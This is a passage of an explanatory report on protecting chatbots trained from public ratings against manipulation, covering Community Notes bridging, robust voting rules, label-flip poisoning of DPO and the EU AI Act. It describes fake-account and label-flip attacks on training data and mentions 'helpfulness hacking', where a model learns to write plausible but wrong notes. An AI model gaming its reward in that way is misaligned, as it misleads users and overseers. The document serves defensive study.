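X began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025, while people continued to rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a proposal co-written by X staff, describes how to train an AI note writer on those ratings through "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model predicts how different kinds of rater would judge a draft note. The developer combines these predictions into the note's expected quality under the Community Notes formula and uses it as the reward, so a draft that pleased one camp but annoyed the other would get a low reward.

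R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives early results for AI writers, though not for this training method. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. The AI notes may be better, or the AI accounts may choose easier posts. A note about a scam is far more likely to be displayed than one about an election.

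Training on the score also creates a new way to game it. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also expect notes to become bland, because the safest way to please both sides is to leave out anything either might dislike. They suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores. A large number of AI notes could also leave each note with fewer human ratings, so each false rating would count for more.

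No developer appears to have announced that it trains a general chatbot this way. The term "reinforcement learning from community feedback" can also mislead, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on citations, which show what a scientific community values but don't require approval from opposing groups.

### What agreement leaves out

People on opposite sides of politics can share a mistake, such as a popular myth about nutrition, and a bridging system would then reward it. The notes that X displays still seem fairly accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research in which the notes largely matched the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. But 96% of notes link to a source that raters can open, while a chatbot's answer often has no source, so approval from both camps would be weaker evidence that the answer is true.

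The formula also places raters along only one dimension, whichever best explains the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this dimension captured the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. When Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, the prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical volunteer rates fewer than 1% of notes, so extra dimensions might mostly fit noise. Truong and colleagues object that people also differ by race, gender, age and class, and a note that left and right agree on can still be unfair to a minority within both.

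The single division matters even more for chatbots, because many attacks have nothing to do with politics. Bridging would help a developer against a partisan crowd but would do little against a seller. A mattress company's fake accounts could have ordinary political records, split between left and right, and nine of them could still reverse the honest raters' 14-to-6 preference on mattresses.

On contested questions, X can leave a note hidden, but a chatbot has to tell the user something. This is a limited problem because a reward model only has to rank the possible answers. For a question about abortion law, an answer that states the law and describes the disagreement fairly would probably score highest, which is close to what Ovadya and Thorburn hope for. The method does more harm when one side rejects a fact. If many people refuse to accept who won an election, a vague answer could score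 higher than a correct one.

The hardest practical problem is that most chatbot answers get one rating or none. Li and colleagues' design partly solves this, because their reward model predicts ratings from the text and so can learn from many similar answers. But the developer still has to know each rater's viewpoint, and the average Arena voter casts only 3.5 votes, fewer than the ten ratings Community Notes requires. Excluding everyone below ten would remove most raters, while including them would mean treating them all as neutral and giving them the most influence. The developer could ask people about their politics instead, but attackers would lie, and many honest users would not want a chatbot company to keep their answers.

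## Aggregation and training rules that limit any one rater

Bridging requires a developer to work out which camp each rater belongs to. A developer can instead limit how far any one rater can move the result, whatever their views. Statisticians measure this protection by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

Suppose eight honest people score an answer 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75 and 80 out of 100, and an attacker adds two false scores. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The median is the middle score or, with ten scores, the point halfway between the fifth and sixth when ranked.

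| Rule | Honest scores only | Two false scores of 0 | Two false scores of −1,000 | False scores out of ten that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69 | 55.2 | −144.8 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 68.7 | 59 | −66 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 68.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 3 |
| Median | 69 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 5 |

A score of −1,000 illustrates "without limit", though few sites would accept one. Although the median has the highest breakdown point, 50%, the two false scores still lowered it by 2.5 points. That could be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

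The median doesn't help with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or choices between two answers, because the median of yes-or-no votes is whatever most people chose. On the mattress topic, where 14 honest people chose answer A and 6 chose B, nine false votes for B reverse both the median and the Bradley–Terry scores.

### Capping each account

The simplest rule is to cap the total weight of each account's votes. Suppose A leads B by 14 votes to 6, and one person then casts nine votes for B from a single account. If the account's total weight is capped at 1, A still leads by 14 to 7. But a cap can't distinguish nine people from one person with nine accounts. The attacker can open nine accounts at 26 cents each, or $2.34 in total, and B wins by 15 to 14.

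A badly designed cap can even help the attacker. Suppose the 20 honest raters have each rated ten answers, only one of them about mattresses, so that a tenth of each rater's vote goes to that topic. A then has 1.4 votes and B has 0.6. One new account that rates nothing else gives B a full vote, so B wins 1.6 to 1.4. The developer can avoid this by applying the cap separately to each topic, though one account could then influence many topics.

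The voting rules in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) guarantee that no contributor can move an item's score by more than L, a number that the site's operator chooses. Once enough people vote, the rules can also recover a preference that everyone shares, even if each person scores only a few items and people use the scale differently. However, the individual limits add up across accounts. With L at 0.01, an attacker with 400 accounts could move a score by up to 4 points, while 20 honest raters could move it by at most 0.2.

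### Rules that give no reason to lie

A developer can also try to remove raters' incentive to lie by using a strategyproof rule. Under such a rule, no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose three users want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and the developer sets the length to the average, 300. The third user can get exactly 600 by asking for 1,500. If the developer uses the median, 200, the third user gains nothing by exaggerating, because asking for 1,500 words leaves the median at 200. Asking for fewer than 200 lowers it, further from the 600 they want.

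This works because the options lie along a line and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. Without such structure, very few rules are strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that choose a winner from people's rankings without chance. Under any such rule, either one voter always decides, or only two outcomes can ever win, or someone can sometimes do better by lying.

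A majority vote between two answers has only two outcomes, so no rater gains by lying if nothing else depends on the vote. But developers combine many votes into one reward model, which ranks many answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that training the model this way implicitly uses the Borda count when raters differ in ways the developer doesn't record. The Borda count gives an answer one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank B above A above C, and two rank A above B above C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, A wins by 7 to 6.

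*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule, meaning one that gives raters no reason to lie. The developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. A lie counts only if the liar is picked, and then the liar gets something they don't want. But an attacker with nine of the 29 accounts that rated mattresses would have a 31% chance of deciding the answer alone.

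Strategyproofness also doesn't take away a seller's influence. Someone who wants the chatbot to recommend their mattress can say so truthfully.

### A median taken across raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who each want the finished model to suit them. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences reward lying. In their example for one method, each of two raters cares about a single quality, say detail for one and warmth for the other. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

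If both raters are honest, the totals are 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The liar gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5. In the worst case, one liar can make the method's result almost worthless to the group by claiming a strong preference about something nobody cares about.

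Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons. For each quality of an answer, the developer takes the median of the weights in the raters' models. Because the weights are uncertain, the developer chooses the policy (the model's way of answering) that does best in the worst case within their margins of error.

This median can block an attack that a median of single votes can't. Suppose one of the qualities is praise for a certain brand, 20 honest raters give it no weight, and nine sellers give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.31, but the median is 0. The sellers would need 21 accounts to raise the median to 1, which would cost about $5.50. Nine blind users who wanted answers that work well with a screen reader would also have no effect on the median.

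The method is only approximately strategyproof. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most that a rater can gain by lying is

κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of qualities, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave out more of what the model could do. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the limit to a tenth. With 100 qualities and Arena's average of 3.5 votes per person, √(d/n) is about 5.3, and it takes 10,000 comparisons per person to bring it down to 0.1. The method therefore suits a small team of paid annotators much better than the public.

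Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that full strategyproofness can greatly reduce average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, fall short of the best possible average satisfaction by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best is 1. For ten raters, that is at most a tenth of what was possible. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result, under which a strategyproof method must either follow one rater, whose favourite may be worthless to everyone else, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

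The median method avoids this limit by assuming that the model can vary each quality independently. Real answers often can't, since more detail usually makes an answer longer. The theorems also assume that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards to future work. Another assumption is that the median of many raters' weights is close to their average, which isn't true in the brand example. The theorems cover a single rater who lies, whatever the others report, but not several accounts that lie together.

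Other researchers have designed payments that reward raters for honest feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical, and Cai and Li point out that developers can't use contracts or performance tests with anonymous users.

### Training losses for wrong labels

Much of the work on wrong labels treats them as mistakes instead of strategy, and changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In ordinary training, a label pulls harder on the scores the more it contradicts them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, weaken this pull by giving each comparison its own correction, δ:

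P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + δ)))

Here A is the answer the rater chose. A positive δ accounts for a strange label as an error without changing the rewards. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, so δ stays at zero for most labels. The formula for δ implies that no label's pull on the reward gap, measured by the size of the loss gradient, can exceed λ. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the chosen answer's reward is 3 points below the other's. The label's pull would be 0.95 under an ordinary loss, but is 0.2 under this one. An honest label that conflicts with the model's current rewards to the same degree is weakened just as much.

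The researchers combined the method with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two public data sets. An AI judge preferred the result to the starting model, which they had already fine-tuned on sample answers for each task, 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries. For ordinary DPO, the figures were 59.9% and 57.7%. The method also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped labels at random.

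The mathematical guarantee from Bukharin and colleagues holds only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps 5% of the labels false. They tested deliberately harmful errors only on simulated robots. When they flipped about a quarter of the comparisons, choosing those with the clearest right answer, one robot trained with their method reached 21% of its ideal performance, compared with 9% under ordinary training.

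Other methods discount surprising labels more heavily. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes fitting the reward model only to the share of comparisons that it can explain best. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), the loss reduces a mislabelled pair's influence towards zero as the pair looks more extreme. These methods need most labels to be honest. Once 15 of 29 votes on mattresses favour B, they may discount the 14 honest votes as surprising.

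### Random errors and chosen errors

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested whether defences against random label errors also stop an attacker. They used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, where a flip would have the largest effect, or with their own earlier attack, which pushes the model towards a chosen target. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference.

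| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving from the starting point | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, built for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

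Noise-corrected DPO did best against random flips, but under the targeted attack it was nearly four times as far off as training with no defence. It assumes that a known share of labels is wrong at random. For a share of 30%, it multiplies each label's loss by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label, so that random errors cancel out on average. But this also gives every label 2.5 times as much influence at the start of training, so false labels that all push in the same direction have more effect.

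The trimming method removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, because flipping their labels would change the model most. It doesn't need to guess which labels are false. An attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label, since the difference between the answers stays the same. Trimming worked very well against the largest-effect attack, which flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than no defence.

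A penalty for moving the model away from its starting point helped against targeted label flips because it limits what the model learns from any label, including honest ones. The penalty therefore also hurts performance when there is no attack. On each of three data sets in smaller tests, the methods with a penalty did at least twice as badly as ordinary DPO when 5% of labels were false, but better than ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% were false.

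Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test. Their main model had only 384 adjustable numbers, and the attacker could rewrite stored labels, which an ordinary user can't do. Their comparison doesn't include Bukharin and colleagues' method, so it's unclear how that method would handle targeted flips on a language model.

### Ratings as a pointer for reviewers

A developer can use the public's ratings to decide what trained reviewers should read, rather than training on those ratings directly. Nine false votes would then send the mattress answers to a reviewer, but the reviewer would supply the label. Meta's reliance on trained annotators for its AI characters is fairly close to this.

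Attackers could still waste the reviewers' time. An attacker with 400 accounts and an AI agent could submit 20,000 false complaints for roughly $300, and reviewers would need about 670 hours to read them at two minutes each. When complaints suddenly surge, reviewers would have to read a random sample instead of all of them.

The result of a review also depends on who the reviewers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists checking annotators against "gold labels" written by the developer's own staff as one option, but notes that technical reports often don't fully explain such choices.

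Before replacing a model, the developer can have people it trusts compare the old and new versions on questions that weren't used in training. Public ratings can't change those judgements, but the test has to include the topic under attack. If one question in 10,000 is about mattresses, a random test of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including one. The developer could add questions on topics where ratings have recently shifted, so that a burst of false ratings makes the affected topic more likely to be tested. The test would probably still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

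The test must also be able to stop a release. The doubts of OpenAI's expert testers did not stop the April 2025 update.

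## The trade-off between openness and robustness

Most defences cost some honest people part of their influence. Phone checks keep people out, reputation weighting discounts newcomers, and robust training weakens honest labels that look surprising. This suggests a general argument:

1. Feedback from anyone reveals faults that developers, paid raters and other models miss.
2. A rule that lets unknown raters change the outcome also lets fake raters change it.
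3. A filter strict enough to stop fake raters also removes honest people who are new, anonymous or unusual.
4. So more openness costs robustness.

### What users notice

Users seem to notice things that models miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints helped models fix their answers. They also measured how detailed the feedback has to be, by planting errors in answers to hard questions, such as programming and maths problems, and asking two models to revise the answers.

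| Feedback the model received | Fixed by large model | Fixed by small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down conveys little more than that the answer is wrong, so even a simple button seems useful, though much less so than a written explanation. But the feedback in this test was simulated and always true, and the models only revised individual answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't test this.

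They also speculate that users supply information a model can't get by copying another model or improving itself. If so, AI judges can't replace users. They cite *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by Don-Yehiya and others, on the potential of feedback from ordinary conversations. They warn that undervaluing this feedback could hold back open models.

Paid raters may not be a good substitute either. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites a finding that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated generated text very differently than school teachers did.

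Instead of taking feedback from everyone, a developer could ask only 1,000 randomly chosen users. An attacker with 400 accounts among ten million would have about a 4% chance of getting even one onto this panel, and the panel would still notice common faults. But if a fault affects one user in 100,000, the panel has only a 1% chance of including anyone affected, while about 100 people in the whole user base could report it. The case for taking feedback from everyone is therefore strongest for rare faults.

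### Identical ratings have identical effects

Suppose nine new users give an answer a thumbs-down, and the developer's system changes the model as a result. If nine fake accounts with the same details sent the same ratings at the same times, the system would receive the same data and make the same change. Any rule for handling feedback would treat the two groups alike. Resnick and Sami proved that limiting the damage from fake accounts means discarding information from honest newcomers, and they quantified part of that loss.

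The argument is weaker when the developer can check what a rater says. If a stranger reports that the chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, a pharmacist can look up the dose, and it doesn't matter who the stranger is. An attacker who reports a real mistake only helps. The developer can therefore let strangers correct the chatbot's answers about doses without giving liars the same power. Checking doesn't work for matters of taste, or for a thumbs-down without a comment, which contains no claim to check.

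### Who gets filtered out

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods for detecting bad raters from their ratings alone. They used two data sets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, partly from other evidence such as attention checks. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of the raters were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 survey questions, and 40 were spammers.

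Each method ranked the raters by reliability and removed those at the bottom. On the survey, none was ever more accurate than assuming that everyone was honest. On the harmful-language data, two of the three helped a little. They did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters, although 15% were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that a developer should remove fewer than 5%, because stricter filtering moved the average rating away from the honest raters' average.

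Most spammers' ratings looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people more often than an honest person with a minority opinion does, so the methods often removed the honest person. Two data sets are a narrow basis for these findings, but Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and found no others with the records they needed.

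*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that demographic groups can apply different criteria to the same task, so this kind of filter probably affects some groups more than others. Minority views can also be lost without a filter. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) cites research showing that this happens when everyone's labels are combined into one.

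Strict filters do have benefits. In an experiment on AI-generated images in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), 60 crowdworkers estimated the probability of preferring X to Y and of preferring Y to X. The researchers dropped anyone whose two estimates added up to more than 110%, which left 29 people and gave clearer results. But the filter may also have removed people who knew which images they liked and were just bad at estimating probabilities.

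Wikipedia blocks edits made through Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) explains that Wikipedia fights vandalism by blocking addresses, and Tor would let vandals evade these blocks. The Tor block sometimes failed, and in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), Tran, Hill and colleagues found 11,363 edits that got through.

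Reviewers who didn't know the source of each edit judged 70.1% of a sample of Wikipedia edits made through Tor to be harmless, compared with 72.1% for other people without accounts and 64.6% for the first edits of people with new accounts. By this measure, Wikipedia was blocking Tor users whose edits were about as good as those of newcomers it let in.

Tor users caused more trouble in other ways. Editors undid 41% of their changes to articles, compared with 30% for other people without accounts and 35% for first edits. Tran and colleagues found 30 cases in which Tor users broke Wikipedia's rule against repeatedly undoing other people's edits, compared with 13 across all three comparison groups. Edits from Tor might also be worse if Wikipedia lifted its block on Tor, because banned vandals would have more reason to use it.

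### Whether openness must cost robustness

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't always follow, because honest raters make an attack harder. On the mattress topic, an attacker needed nine false votes to outweigh 20 honest raters. If translating the feedback form brought in 20 more honest raters with the same tastes, the attacker would need 17, so opening the channel would make it more robust. Openness reduces robustness when it makes false ratings easier to submit without bringing in enough honest ones to compensate, for example when a developer drops its limit on ratings per account.

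How much a developer loses by restricting feedback also depends on how it uses that feedback. If it reads reports from anyone but trains only on labels from trusted reviewers, it keeps much of the benefit of openness, because a single report can reveal a fault.

Attackers can flood reviewers with false reports, and reviewers may fail to recognise a real fault when a user reports it. If none of them speaks Welsh, for example, they may dismiss a correct complaint about the chatbot's Welsh.

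Another objection is that personhood credentials would let a developer check people's identities without learning their names. But credentials can't show that raters are honest. Users may also behave differently if they no longer feel anonymous, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns about logins on Arena. A credential avoids this second problem only if users believe it protects their privacy.

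Better detectors and voting rules don't remove the trade-off between openness and robustness. Even an accurate detector flags more honest people than attackers when attackers are rare. Strategyproof voting rules can deprive a group of most of the satisfaction it could have had.

### A charity and a hidden campaign

Suppose a chatbot puts bus times in tables, and a fault in its app makes blind users' screen readers read every line and dash aloud. A charity asks members in its newsletter to give these answers a thumbs-down and suggests a comment to paste in. Over two days, 40 people do so, most from new accounts.

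Now suppose the app has no such fault, but the maker of a rival timetable app wants the chatbot to stop showing bus times in tables. The rival opens 40 accounts and sends the same ratings, with the same comment, at the same times.

A filter that uses only these ratings can't tell the charity from the company. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely afterwards. A strict filter would reject both groups, and a lenient one would accept both. The developer needs other information, such as:

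- **The number of people.** A credential would expose one employee with 40 accounts, but not a company that had paid 40 people.
- **The accounts' histories.** Months of ordinary use would count in the charity's favour, but many of its members are new, and the company could have prepared sleeper accounts.
- **A public organiser.** The developer can find the newsletter and phone the charity. The company could invent a charity, but that takes more work and is easier to expose.
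- **The truth of the complaint.** A tester with a screen reader can open the app and listen.

Testing the complaint is the most useful of these, because it makes the raters' motives matter much less. If the tables are unreadable, the developer should fix them no matter who complained. The result is also evidence about who sent the ratings. Suppose, as an invented example, that testing confirms 90% of complaints from real groups and 10% of those from hidden campaigns. If the two sources were equally likely beforehand, a confirmed complaint raises the probability of a real group from 50% to 90%.

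The developer should therefore treat the 40 identical comments as one claim to investigate rather than as 40 votes. The charity loses little, because its members want the problem fixed and one confirmed report is enough for that.

This works less well if the charity's members complain that the chatbot is patronising towards disabled people, because no simple test can settle whether they are right. For subjective tasks, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving more weight to a problem that a single rater flags, even if most raters disagree, and raising the quality scores of raters from minority groups. Both ideas would help the charity's members, but on an open channel an attacker could exploit them by falsely claiming to be disabled and submitting a single rating. It would be safer to use the extra weight to decide what to review, and then consult disabled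 people whom the developer has recruited itself.

### Publishing the votes

Whether to publish ratings is a separate choice from who may submit them. A developer can accept ratings from anyone and keep them secret, or publish the ratings of a small closed panel. Arena publishes the code that calculates its ranking and a fraction of its data, which it says lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders have used its published votes to show how easily first place can change, but in a simulation by Min and colleagues, past votes also made rigging more effective.

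Publishing only a sample of the votes doesn't clearly favour auditors over attackers. With a tenth of the votes, both groups would estimate the scores with margins of error about three times as wide. Auditors could still check the method, but they couldn't look for false votes among those that Arena kept private.

Delaying the release of votes probably hinders attackers more than auditors. Auditors can check last spring's ranking just as well in autumn, while an attacker needs to know how today's models compare. However, a rigged ranking could stand for months before outsiders could check it. Arena could instead show all the votes to a few auditors who agree to keep them private, but everyone else would then have to trust those auditors.

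Publishing votes with the conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. Arena uses automated tools to remove personal data before sharing conversations, but these tools can miss identifying details. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Some companies that might want to game the ranking would therefore still have access to data withheld from the public.

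### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both poisoning and feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 15 doesn't specify how many false ratings a system must withstand. It also doesn't require developers to keep feedback open, so closing the channel could be one way to comply.

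It is debatable whether a user with an ordinary account counts as an unauthorised third party, because the developer has allowed them to rate answers but not to corrupt the training. A regulator could reasonably treat organised false ratings as data poisoning.

A separate rule requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these feedback loops can shift the data away from what the model was trained on. For example, even without an attacker, a hiring tool that recommends mostly men might learn from the employer's resulting hires to recommend more men.

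Both rules cover only high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it learns from ratings, though a version sold for screening job applicants probably would be. The EU has not postponed its separate rules for general-purpose models.

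Article 15 doesn't apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, delays it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.
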